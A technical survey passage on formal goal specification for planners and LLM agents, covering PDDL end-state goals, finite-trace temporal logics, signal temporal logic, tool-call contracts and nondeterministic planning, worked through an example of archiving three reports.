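# Goal specification languages for agents: formal meaning, decomposition into subgoals, and translation from ordinary language

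## Background: agents, planners and what a goal is

A goal specification language is a formal language for stating what an agent should bring about. Its formulas have a meaning exact enough for one program to search for a way to achieve the goal and for another to check whether the agent achieved it. Most English sentences are less exact. For example, an instruction to archive three reports could mean copying them to the archive or moving them there.

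Most of these languages come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the available actions, a starting point and a goal, and searches for a way of acting that satisfies the goal. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built an early planner, STRIPS, at SRI International in 1971. Its input language is the basis of most planning languages in use today, including the standard one, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language).

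Agents driven by large language models (LLMs) take requests in plain sentences and can begin work without a formal goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a system in which an LLM selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robot actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" more strictly, only for systems that sense or change an environment, so a model that reasons at length and then prints a plan does not count.

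### Combining language models with planners

In one common arrangement, a language model translates the request into a formal goal, sometimes along with the rest of the planning problem, and a planner then searches for a plan. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) reviews about 80 papers and technical reports on this kind of work. According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), the attraction is that translation separates interpreting the language from solving the planning problem. Translation also lets people use planners without writing formulas. For example, in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had models translate goals that video game testers wrote informally.

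In the system described in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the goals and a planner finds the actions to achieve them. For example, when a user asks for Monday's forecast in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's in Nice, the language model writes three goals, one per forecast, without specifying how to get them. The planner works out that a forecast needs coordinates and a date, and returns five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. It records that coordinates are available but not which city they belong to, so a language model adds a lookup for Nice and another date lookup during execution, making seven calls in total. Across four benchmarks, the system beat a standard tool-calling agent by up to 28.9 points. Replacing the planner with an LLM lowered performance by up to 16.8 points.

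The model can also propose subgoals and leave the steps between them to a planner. In *TGPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a sequence of formal subgoals for a household robot, and a planner solves each one from the state that the previous one left. On long tasks with explicit instructions, the system succeeded 77.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% for GPT-5 writing the actions directly and 2.1% for LLM+P, a method in which a prompted model writes the whole planning problem at once. The comparison favours the trained system, because its training tasks came from the same generator as the test tasks. A language model also did part of the grading. A fairer comparison is with a variant that Liu and colleagues trained on the same data to write actions without a planner, which succeeded 55.4% of the time. The robotics system VLM-TAMP, described in *Neurosymbolic Embodied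 Agents* (2026), similarly uses a vision-language model to propose subgoals and a planner to enforce what the robot's joints and the room's geometry allow.

A language model can also plan by itself, and the older evidence that this does not work is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new tasks in PDDL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best classical planner they ran solved 234. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, found much worse results. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, fell to 20% accuracy or below when they had to plan the rearrangement of 30 blocks from a description in prose. When Gemini 3 Flash translated the description for a planner instead, it stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. That score is a little generous,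 because the planner timed out on the larger problems and Jiang and colleagues therefore counted a correct translation as a correct plan. Much of the gap between the two papers is probably explained by which model plans and whether it starts from prose or from PDDL.

An LLM that plans alone still needs a formal goal, because its plan still has to be checked. An LLM is not guaranteed to produce valid plans, or to find a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through a validator, a program that checks each step and then whether the goal is met.

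### The planning task

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give the standard definition. A planning task is a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where

- S is a set of states,
- A is a set of actions,
- γ is a transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state,
- s₀ is the starting state,
- G is the set of goal states, a subset of S.

The function γ is partial because some actions are impossible in some states, and γ is undefined for those pairs. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if each action is possible in the state reached by the actions before it, and valid if it is executable and its final state is in G.

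Nobody writes γ out as a list, since it would be far too long. A domain model describes it compactly. The model names the kinds of object, the predicates (properties or relations that can be true or false of objects) and the actions. As *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) sets it out, each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, add effects, which become true, and delete effects, which become false. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false. The next state is then

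γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, take the current facts, remove what the action deletes and put in what it adds.

The archiving request is small enough to write out in full. There are three reports, r1, r2 and r3. The predicate orig(r) means that the original of report r exists, and the predicate arch(r) means that the archive holds a copy of it. The agent has two actions.

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
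|---|---|---|---|
| copy(r) | orig(r) | arch(r) | nothing |
| delete(r) | orig(r) | nothing | orig(r) |

At the start, all three originals exist and the archive is empty. Three reports with two predicates each make six possible facts, each true or false, so there are 2⁶ = 64 states. Each report is in one of four situations: O (original only), B (both original and archived copy), A (archived copy only) or N (neither). A state can be written as a three-letter word, with one letter per report in order.

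| | r2 in O | r2 in B | r2 in A | r2 in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 in O | OOO OOB OOA OON | OBO OBB OBA OBN | OAO OAB OAA OAN | ONO ONB ONA ONN |
| r1 in B | BOO BOB BOA BON | BBO BBB BBA BBN | BAO BAB BAA BAN | BNO BNB BNA BNN |
| r1 in A | AOO AOB AOA AON | ABO ABB ABA ABN | AAO AAB AAA AAN | ANO ANB ANA ANN |
| r1 in N | NOO NOB NOA NON | NBO NBB NBA NBN | NAO NAB NAA NAN | NNO NNB NNA NNN |

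The agent starts in state OOO and can reach all 64 states, but it cannot always go back. Both actions need the original, so neither can change a report once it is in A or N, and a report in N is permanently lost.

Suppose the person wants the reports moved, so that the only goal state is AAA. Here is one plan, with the state after each step:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | OOO |
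| 1 | copy(r1) | BOO |
| 2 | copy(r2) | BBO |
| 3 | copy(r3) | BBB |
| 4 | delete(r1) | ABB |
| 5 | delete(r2) | AAB |
| 6 | delete(r3) | AAA |

No shorter plan exists, because each report must be copied and deleted. There are 90 plans of this length, one for each ordering of the six actions that copies each report before deleting it. If delete(r1) comes before copy(r1), the plan cannot be executed, because there is nothing left to copy.

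### Histories and policies

A history, also called a trace or a trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions that one run of the agent produces. The table above shows the history OOO, copy(r1), BOO, copy(r2), and so on to AAA. Two histories can end in the same state but differ along the way, as the histories of those 90 plans do.

A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, treat it as a mapping from states to actions. One policy for the archiving agent is to copy the lowest-numbered report in O if there is one, otherwise delete the original of the lowest-numbered report in B if there is one, and otherwise stop. Starting from OOO, this policy produces the history above.

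A policy has an advantage over a fixed plan when actions can fail. Suppose copy(r) sometimes changes nothing. The fixed plan goes wrong because it moves on to the deletions whether or not the copies exist, while the policy repeats the copy because the report is still in O. The policy can now lead to many possible histories, some with seven steps and some with ten, and a person who judges the policy has to judge all of them together.

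### Syntax, semantics and the meaning of a goal

The syntax of a language determines which strings of symbols are formulas, and its semantics determines what makes a formula true. For each goal language they discuss, Baral and Zhao first give a grammar, then list the conditions under which each kind of formula holds. Separating the two matters in practice because a program can check a formula's syntax without any information about what the person wanted.

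In the semantics of goals, the meaning of a goal is the set of things that satisfy it, and everything later depends on this definition. In the simplest case, those things are states. *PDDL-ART* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, defines the goal as a logical formula that characterises the set of desired world states. Four formulas about the reports show how much these sets can differ. In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

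| Formula | States that satisfy it | A shortest plan from OOO |
|---|---|---|
| arch(r1) ∧ arch(r2) ∧ arch(r3) | 8 | copy all three |
| the same, ∧ ¬orig(r1) ∧ ¬orig(r2) ∧ ¬orig(r3) | 1 | copy all three, delete all three |
| ¬orig(r1) ∧ ¬orig(r2) ∧ ¬orig(r3) | 8 | delete all three |
| arch(r1) ∨ arch(r2) ∨ arch(r3) | 56 | copy r1 |

All four are syntactically correct. Two formulas with the same set express the same goal, even if they look different, and making a goal stricter means shrinking its set.

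Sets of states cannot express everything people ask for. Suppose the person wants all three copies safely made before the agent deletes anything. Of the 90 six-step plans, 36 comply and 54 do not, but all 90 end in AAA, so we cannot distinguish them by their final states. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals*, Bacchus and Kabanza (1996) proposed that a goal should pick out desirable sequences of states, or histories. They wrote such goals in a temporal logic, which has operators for words like "always" and "until".

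Baral and Zhao go further and treat a goal as a set of policies. In one of their examples, an agent tries to reach a given place through actions with uncertain results, and they list which of five policies satisfy each of a dozen goals. Exactly one policy satisfies their formula for "trying one's best", and none satisfies the goal of being certain to arrive.

### Why the exact meaning matters

Corrêa and colleagues used satisficing planning for their tests, where "any valid plan is acceptable", even when a shorter one exists. The planner may return any plan that satisfies the formula, without checking whether the person would accept it.

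Suppose someone wants the reports moved from the working folder to the archive, but the planner receives the formula in the table's third row, which requires only that no originals remain. Three deletions satisfy it. The agent ends in NNN with every report destroyed, and the planner has worked correctly. A formula that is too loose can also go unnoticed when the planner happens to produce the wanted result. Suppose the person wants archive copies and wants to keep the originals, but the goal is the formula in the top row, which requires only that all three copies exist. A planner that looks for the shortest plan makes three copies and stops in BBB, which is what the person wanted. A planner that accepts any valid plan may instead return the six-step one, which ends in AAA with the originals gone, because AAA also satisfies the formula.

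Syntax checking gives little protection here. Dantas and colleagues report that language models' translations tend to be syntactically valid far more often than they are correct in meaning, and *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* cites the same problem with whole domain models. A parser will catch a missing bracket but not a ∨ where the person meant ∧. A planner given that formula will copy one report, stop, and prove that it met the goal.

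The agent also cannot directly observe whether the person is satisfied. Shrestha and colleagues say explicitly that their agent has no access to the user's verdict. It relies instead on a condition that requires, for each result the user requested, a tool call that a verifier has checked against the request. Every agent that stops by itself uses some completion condition of this kind, formal or not, and whether it stops at the right point depends on how well that condition matches what the person had in mind.

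Three questions follow. The first is which formal languages can express the goals people give to agents driven by language models, given that some of those goals concern states, others histories and others policies. The second is how to represent a goal so that an agent can split it into subgoals and still achieve what the whole goal required. The third is what goes wrong when a person's sentence is translated into a formula.

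## Goals about the end state and goals about the whole history

Whether an agent satisfies an end-state goal depends only on the last state it reaches. Whether it satisfies a history goal can also depend on what happened earlier, such as the order of two events or whether a forbidden state ever occurred. Planning languages began with end-state goals, and many planners still accept only those.

### End-state goals in STRIPS and PDDL

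In basic STRIPS, a goal is a list of facts that must all hold at the end. Facts outside the list may be true or false. The list can't include negated facts, so someone who wants the originals gone has to add a predicate gone(r), have delete(r) make it true, and put gone(r1), gone(r2) and gone(r3) in the goal. This is a small change. As Nebel (2000) recounts in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, Bäckström showed in 1995 that the simple variants of STRIPS are equally expressive, even when translations between them must preserve plan length.

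PDDL accepts a wider range of formulas, including "not", "or" and quantifiers. This is the task of moving the three reports:

```
(define (problem move-reports)
  (:domain archive)
  (:objects r1 r2 r3 - report)
  (:init (orig r1) (orig r2) (orig r3))
  (:goal (forall (?r - report)
           (and (arch ?r) (not (orig ?r))))))
```

A question mark marks a variable, and the goal is that every report has an archived copy and no original. With three reports, the quantifier abbreviates a conjunction of six conditions, and only AAA satisfies all six. Similarly, (exists (?r - report) (arch ?r)) abbreviates arch(r1) ∨ arch(r2) ∨ arch(r3). PDDL has also had numeric conditions since version 2.1. For example, (<= (archive-size) 500) limits the archive's final size, provided that the domain model specifies how each copy changes archive-size.

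Planners handle these goals well because nothing before the current state matters. To test the goal, a planner looks at the current facts. If two sequences of actions lead to the same state, it can discard the longer one. The 90 six-step plans for our task pass through only 27 states, since each report is always in O, B or A. With ten reports, there would be about 2.4 quadrillion shortest plans but only 59,049 states. A planner can also use the current state alone to estimate the distance to the goal, and use that estimate to guide its search.

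### What the last state leaves out

Suppose the archive must receive r1 before r2. The agent can reach BBO by copying either report first, and nothing in BBO or any later state shows which came first.

Maintenance goals raise the same problem, though in some domains the final state is enough to show that the goal was met. Suppose the person wants at least one version of every report to exist at all times. In our domain, a final state of AAA shows that this was the case, because a report in N never comes back. If we added an action that restores a lost report from a backup, AAA would no longer prove that every report had existed throughout.

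Or suppose the person never wants more than one report to be in both places at once, perhaps because colleagues might edit the wrong copies. The plan in the previous section, which copies all three reports before deleting anything, still ends in AAA but breaks this rule at its second step.

### Linear temporal logic over finite histories

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to describe programs that run indefinitely, so its formulas concern infinite histories. Most tasks that people give to agents end. The version for finite histories, LTLf, has the same syntax:

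φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any fact, X means "next" and U means "until". De Giacomo and Vardi give the semantics in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Take a history with states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Then, at position i,

- p holds if p is one of the facts in sᵢ,
- ¬φ holds if φ does not,
- φ ∧ ψ holds if both φ and ψ do,
- X φ holds if i < n and φ holds at position i + 1,
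- φ U ψ holds if ψ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

The whole history satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The other common operators are abbreviations.

| Operator | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| F φ | eventually φ | true U φ |
| G φ | always φ | ¬F ¬φ |
| Last | this is the last state | ¬X true |

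It is easy to make a mistake when translating a goal from PDDL to LTLf, because a plain condition applies to the last state in a PDDL goal but to the first state in LTLf. If "moved" abbreviates the six conditions that hold only in AAA, the LTLf formula for reaching AAA is F(Last ∧ moved). The formula "moved" by itself is false because the agent begins in OOO.

The order goal is ¬arch(r2) U arch(r1), and 45 of the 90 plans satisfy it. The maintenance goal for r1 is G(orig(r1) ∨ arch(r1)).

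### The 90 plans and the 6

For the rule about duplicates, let both(r) stand for orig(r) ∧ arch(r), and let

two = (both(r1) ∧ both(r2)) ∨ (both(r1) ∧ both(r3)) ∨ (both(r2) ∧ both(r3)).

The complete goal is then

F(Last ∧ moved) ∧ G ¬two.

We can count the plans that satisfy it by writing c for a copy and d for a deletion. A six-step plan must follow one of five patterns, because the agent can never have deleted more originals than it has copied. Each pattern allows six orders for copying the reports. At each deletion, the agent can choose any report that is then in both places.

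| Pattern | Choices | Plans | Most reports in both places at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| c d c d c d | 6 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 6 | 1 |
| c d c c d d | 6 × 1 × 2 × 1 | 12 | 2 |
| c c d d c d | 6 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 12 | 2 |
| c c d c d d | 6 × 2 × 2 × 1 | 24 | 2 |
| c c c d d d | 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 | 36 | 3 |

Only the six plans in the top row satisfy the goal. They finish moving one report before starting on the next, as in the history OOO, BOO, AOO, ABO, AAO, AAB, AAA.

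The 36 plans in the bottom row are the ones that make all three copies before deleting anything. A person could easily ask for both that precaution and the rule about duplicates. Each requirement is compatible with AAA on its own, but no plan of any length satisfies both, because the precaution forces the agent through BBB.

### Trajectory constraints in PDDL

PDDL3, which Gerevini and Long (2006) describe in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, brought some of this into the standard planning language. A plan is valid in PDDL3 if its whole sequence of states satisfies the goal, whereas earlier versions tested only the last state. The new conditions, called trajectory constraints, include these:

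| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (always φ) | φ holds in every state |
| (sometime φ) | φ holds in at least one state |
| (at-most-once φ) | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | if φ holds in a state, ψ held in an earlier one |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | if φ holds in a state, ψ holds then or later |
| (within 10 φ) | φ holds at some point within the first 10 steps |

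The order goal becomes (sometime-before (arch r2) (arch r1)). The rule about duplicates becomes

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?r ?s - report)
    (imply (and (orig ?r) (arch ?r) (orig ?s) (arch ?s))
           (= ?r ?s)))))
```

that is, if r and s are both in two places, they are the same report.

Gerevini and Long also let people put constraints in the domain model, for legal rules or operating procedures that every plan must respect even though nothing physical enforces them. (PDDL3 has preferences too, which a plan may violate at a cost.)

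The constraints cover less than LTLf. Gerevini and Long chose a few fixed combinations of operators over free nesting, so a rule like "once r1 is in the archive, never touch r2 again", which nests one "always" inside another, has no constraint of its own. They also restricted the constraints to states. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* later introduced constraints on actions. Few people seem to use constraints in practice. The online guide Planning.wiki rates planners' support for them as medium and their usage as low.

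### Pure-past temporal logic

LTLf formulas look forward from the first state. Pure-past temporal logic looks back from the last one. Its two basic operators are Y ("yesterday") and S ("since"). At position i,

- Y φ holds if i ≥ 1 and φ holds at position i − 1,
- φ S ψ holds if ψ holds at some position k ≤ i, and φ holds at every position after k up to and including i.

"Once φ", written O φ, is true S φ. "Historically φ", written H φ, is ¬O ¬φ, which means that φ has held at every position so far. A history satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its last position. The goal for the reports is therefore

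moved ∧ H ¬two,

in which the end-state part is an ordinary PDDL goal and only the rule about duplicates needs a temporal operator.

Many rules are easier to state in pure-past logic. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of an agent that must pay a fee before each bus ride: H(bus → Y(¬bus S fee)). Whenever the agent boards a bus, it must have paid since it last boarded one. Obligations about the future are more awkward to state. "Every request gets a reply" is G(request → F reply) in LTLf. In pure-past logic it is ¬(¬reply S (request ∧ ¬reply)), which means that no request is still waiting for a reply.

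The two logics can express exactly the same goals, but the best algorithms known in 2022 for translating between them could produce a formula triply exponential in the size of the original. People who want the benefits of pure-past logic are therefore better off writing the goal in it directly.

### Turning a history goal into an end-state goal

A planner that accepts only end-state goals can still handle a history goal if the state includes some record of the past. The following construction does this for G ¬two.

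**From formula to automaton.** A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a sequence one item at a time. It accepts the sequence if it finishes in one of its accepting states. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the histories that satisfy the formula. The automaton for our formula has two internal states, "ok", which is accepting, and "broken", which is not. It starts in ok, moves to broken if it reads a state in which "two" holds, and then stays there.

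**From automaton to a larger planning task.** Pair each state s of the domain with each internal state q of the automaton. If δ is the automaton's transition function, the new transition function is

γ′((s, q), a) = (γ(s, a), δ(q, γ(s, a))).

The action changes the domain state, and then the automaton reads the result. There are at most 64 × 2 = 128 pairs. The state AAA has become two, (AAA, ok) and (AAA, broken). Six of the 90 plans end in (AAA, ok) and the other 84 in (AAA, broken), so the last state now shows which plans followed the rule.

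The larger task can be written in PDDL by adding one predicate for each internal state of the automaton. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoding in which an extra action updates these predicates, and a switch forces the planner to alternate between this action and the ordinary ones. This makes plans about twice as long, and the update actions must be removed from the plan afterwards. The goal is now moved ∧ ok, which any planner that supports the encoding can handle.

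For pure-past goals, De Giacomo and colleagues do without the automaton. They use the fact that

φ S ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)),

so a planner can work out the value of a "since" formula now from the current facts and the formula's value one step ago. It needs one extra predicate for each Y or S in the goal. In our case, a single predicate is enough: seen-two, which means that "two" held in some earlier state. Each action gets a conditional effect, an effect that happens only if a given condition held beforehand:

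```
(:action delete
  :parameters (?r - report)
  :precondition (orig ?r)
  :effect (and (not (orig ?r))
               (when (two) (seen-two))))
```

The action copy gets the same extra line, and the goal becomes moved ∧ ¬two ∧ ¬seen-two. Here is a plan that reaches AAA but fails:

| Action | State afterwards | two | seen-two |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | OOO | false | false |
| copy(r1) | BOO | false | false |
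| copy(r2) | BBO | true | false |
| delete(r1) | ABO | false | true |
| delete(r2) | AAO | false | true |
| copy(r3) | AAB | false | true |
| delete(r3) | AAA | false | true |

De Giacomo and colleagues add no extra actions, so a plan for the enlarged task is also a plan for the original one. They also offer a shortcut for "historically", H φ = φ ∧ Y(H φ), but it fails at the first state because every Y formula is false there. Writing H φ as ¬O ¬φ avoids the problem. The method needs a planner that supports conditional effects. Nebel proved that no general method can compile conditional effects away if plans may grow only linearly.

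### What history goals cost

The table gives the worst-case difficulty of planning, measured in the size of the domain model and the goal together.

| Kind of goal | Each action has one outcome | Actions can have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| End-state | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Pure-past | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTLf | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class.

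Pure-past goals are computationally no harder than end-state goals in the worst case, because the translation above turns a pure-past goal into an end-state goal and makes the task only polynomially larger.

LTLf requires extra computation because the future is uncertain. Whether an LTLf formula is true can depend on states the agent has yet to reach, so its most compact automaton may be nondeterministic. Such an automaton can have several possible moves after the same input, and it accepts if some sequence of moves succeeds. When each action has one outcome, the planner chooses the whole future, so it can choose the automaton's moves along with the actions. When actions have several outcomes, a move that suits one outcome may be wrong for another, so the planner needs a deterministic automaton. This may require a separate internal state for every set of internal states in the original.

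Ignoring constants, an LTLf formula of size n can need a nondeterministic automaton with 2ⁿ states and a deterministic one with 2 to the power 2ⁿ. A pure-past formula with n temporal operators needs n true-or-false memories, which have 2ⁿ combinations. For n = 5, the bounds for a deterministic automaton are about 4.3 billion states for LTLf and 32 for pure-past logic. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) derives this saving from an older theorem about reversed languages. These are worst cases, but the LTLf automaton for G ¬two has only two states.

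It can also be useful to check whether any history satisfies a set of requirements. For LTLf this problem is also PSPACE-complete, but *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that it drops to NP-complete if the history's length is bounded. The check would catch the clash between the precaution and the rule about duplicates, as long as the formula also describes the starting state and the actions. De Giacomo and Vardi show how to write a STRIPS domain as an LTLf formula for this purpose.

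### Formulas written for infinite histories

Because LTL and LTLf share a syntax, people can copy a formula from one to the other without noticing that its meaning has changed. Suppose someone wants an agent to keep backing up the archive and writes G F backup, "always, eventually, a backup". Over an infinite history, this requires infinitely many backups. Over a finite history, it requires only a backup in the last state, because "eventually" can only mean "now" in that state, and a backup there also satisfies "eventually" for every earlier state. An agent that makes one backup just before stopping therefore satisfies the formula, while one that makes a hundred backups and then sends a report does not.

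Over an infinite history, F G backup means that from some point on a backup is always in progress. Over a finite history, it also means only that a backup is in progress at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that directly nesting "always" and "eventually" is never useful in LTLf. The nesting is still meaningful with a condition between them. For example, G(request → F reply) requires a reply to every request before the history ends.

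Negation also behaves differently in the last state of a finite history. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) points out that ¬X p and X ¬p are equivalent over infinite histories but not over finite ones. In the last state, ¬X p is true and X ¬p is false because no next state exists. However, *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) identifies classes of formulas for which equivalence over finite histories coincides with equivalence over infinite ones.

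If the agent is meant to run indefinitely, such as a service that archives each new report, a finite-history logic needs an extension. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) keeps the finite-history formulas and adds quantifiers that require a formula to hold for every beginning of an infinite history, some beginning, infinitely many beginnings, or all but finitely many. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates ordinary LTL into this form.

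An unfinished run is different again because it is finite now but will get longer. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) discusses a logic for such runs whose three verdicts are true, false and undetermined. For example, G ¬two is undetermined after BOO, but after BBO it is false whatever the agent does next.

### Deadlines and numeric margins

LTLf counts steps and deals in facts that are either true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is about quantities that vary over real time. Its basic conditions compare a quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time limits. For example, with times in seconds and disk space in gigabytes,

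F[0,60](archived ≥ 3) ∧ G[0,60](free ≥ 5)

means that the archive holds three reports at some point within a minute, and that free disk space stays at 5 GB or more for the whole minute.

Later work gave STL a numeric semantics called robustness, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. The robustness of x ≥ c at time t is x(t) − c. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, "always" takes the lowest value in the time window and "eventually" takes the highest. If the lowest free space during the run is 5.8 GB, the robustness of the disk condition is 0.8. If it is 4.9 GB, the robustness is −0.1 and the run has failed. An optimiser can use these numbers to select plans with a larger margin.

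When the archive holds exactly three reports, the robustness of archived ≥ 3 is 0, so the robustness of the whole formula cannot exceed 0 however much disk space is free. Evaluating the "and" means comparing a margin in reports with a margin in gigabytes, so whoever writes the formula has to choose sensible scales. This kind of robustness also ignores spare time, so finishing in 20 seconds scores the same as finishing in 59.

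### Requirements on an agent's tool calls

A language model agent often works in an environment that nobody has fully modelled. Its tool calls are easier to observe, and in two systems from 2026, requirements apply to the sequence of calls.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses LTLf. Each position in the history is an action by the agent, so X refers to the agent's next action. The basic conditions are tests that a program can run without a language model. Call(T) is true if the agent calls tool T, and Cnt(T) ≤ 2 is true if it has called T at most twice. Other predicates test arguments, results and permissions. A contract pairs a guarantee about the agent with an assumption about its environment. ContrAgent compiles each into an automaton and keeps the counters outside the automaton so that it remains finite.

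| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Refund only after a policy check | (¬Call(refund) U Call(check)) ∨ G ¬Call(refund) |
| No changes to a file after a money-laundering check | G(Call(aml) → G ¬Call(modify)) |
| At most two transfers | G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2) |

The refund formula has a second half because "until" requires its right-hand side to happen eventually. Without the second half, an agent that never issued a refund would still have to run a policy check.

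Xiao and colleagues give a fourth example that does not match its description. The requirement is that after reading untrusted content, the agent must get confirmation again before sending anything. Their formula is (¬Call(send) U Call(confirm)) ∨ G ¬Call(send), which never mentions reading. It wrongly rejects an agent that sends a message without having read anything untrusted. It also accepts an agent that gets confirmation, then reads untrusted content, then sends, which is the case the rule should prevent. Putting the formula inside a condition fixes both problems:

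G(untrusted → ((¬Call(send) U Call(confirm)) ∨ G ¬Call(send))).

ContrAgent can express only rules that can be checked from the agent's tool calls. For a set of customer-service policies, Xiao and colleagues formalised 37 rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out rules that depend on facts in the environment's database.

Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026) present in *SOTERIA*, uses first-order logic, with variables that range over individual calls. The rule that an agent may cancel an airline reservation only after checking that no flight on it has been flown becomes

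∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true.

For every cancellation c, an earlier check c′ on the same reservation returned "true". The symbol ≺ means "happened before". An LTLf formula like the one for refunds would accept an agent that checked one reservation and cancelled another. ContrAgent can compare an argument with a stored value, but its formulas have no variable that ranges over all reservations, including ones nobody knew about when the rule was written.

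Soteria also has a relation for data flow. One rule requires that the amount of a refund depend on the result of an earlier reservation lookup, so an agent that makes up the amount violates the rule even if the guess is correct. The relation does not guarantee the right amount, since an agent that used the lookup to calculate twice the correct refund would still satisfy it.

He and colleagues define success with both kinds of goal. An agent's run is useful if it leaves the environment in the state the task called for, such as the reservation being cancelled. It is conformant if the history of calls satisfies every rule and each call meets its tool's precondition. A run that cancels the right reservation without checking it first is useful but not conformant.

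The rule about duplicate reports shows what changes when a formula is about calls. In Soteria's notation, we could write

∀c₁: Copy. ∀c₂: Copy. c₁ ≺ c₂ → ∃d: Delete. c₁ ≺ d ∧ d ≺ c₂ ∧ d.report = c₁.report.

Between any two copies, the agent must delete the original of the report it copied first. Of the 90 six-step plans, this rule accepts the same six as G ¬two. But if the call to delete r1 returns an error and leaves the original in place, and the agent goes on to copy r2, two reports are in both places even though the sequence of calls satisfies the formula. Adding the condition that d succeeded fixes this, provided that the tool reports its failures correctly.

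## Goals when actions can fail

Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of plans and policies, that copy(r) sometimes changes nothing. In the version of PDDL for such actions, the effect lists the possible outcomes:

```
(:action copy
  :parameters (?r - report)
  :precondition (orig ?r)
  :effect (oneof (arch ?r) (and)))
```

Here (and) is an empty effect. The transition function γ now returns a set of states, so copying r1 from OOO leads either to BOO or back to OOO. Researchers call this setting fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning. "Fully observable" means the agent sees which outcome occurred.

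When actions can fail, some of a policy's histories may end in AAA while others do not, so a person who wants the reports moved also has to decide which histories must succeed.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, set out three standard answers. If the goal is to reach a state in which p holds, a policy is

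- a weak solution if at least one of its histories reaches p,
- a strong solution if all of its histories reach p,
- a strong cyclic solution if p remains reachable under the policy from every state the policy can lead to.

Suppose each copy succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and deletions always work. Here are three policies for moving the reports:

| Policy | Chance of reaching AAA | Weak | Strong cyclic | Strong |
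|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy each report once, then delete all the originals | 0.9³ = 0.729 | yes | no | no |
| Try each copy up to twice, then delete the originals that have copies | 0.99³ ≈ 0.970 | yes | no | no |
| Retry each copy until it succeeds, then delete the originals | 1 in the limit | yes | yes | no |

The first policy destroys at least one report in 27.1% of runs. A more careful version that deletes only the originals that have copies would also be a weak solution with a 0.729 chance of success. Neither the term "weak solution" nor the probability of success therefore indicates whether a failure is harmless.

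The two-attempt policy is not strong cyclic because it can stop in a state from which a third attempt might have worked. It also needs memory, because the state after a failed first copy is OOO, the same as at the start.

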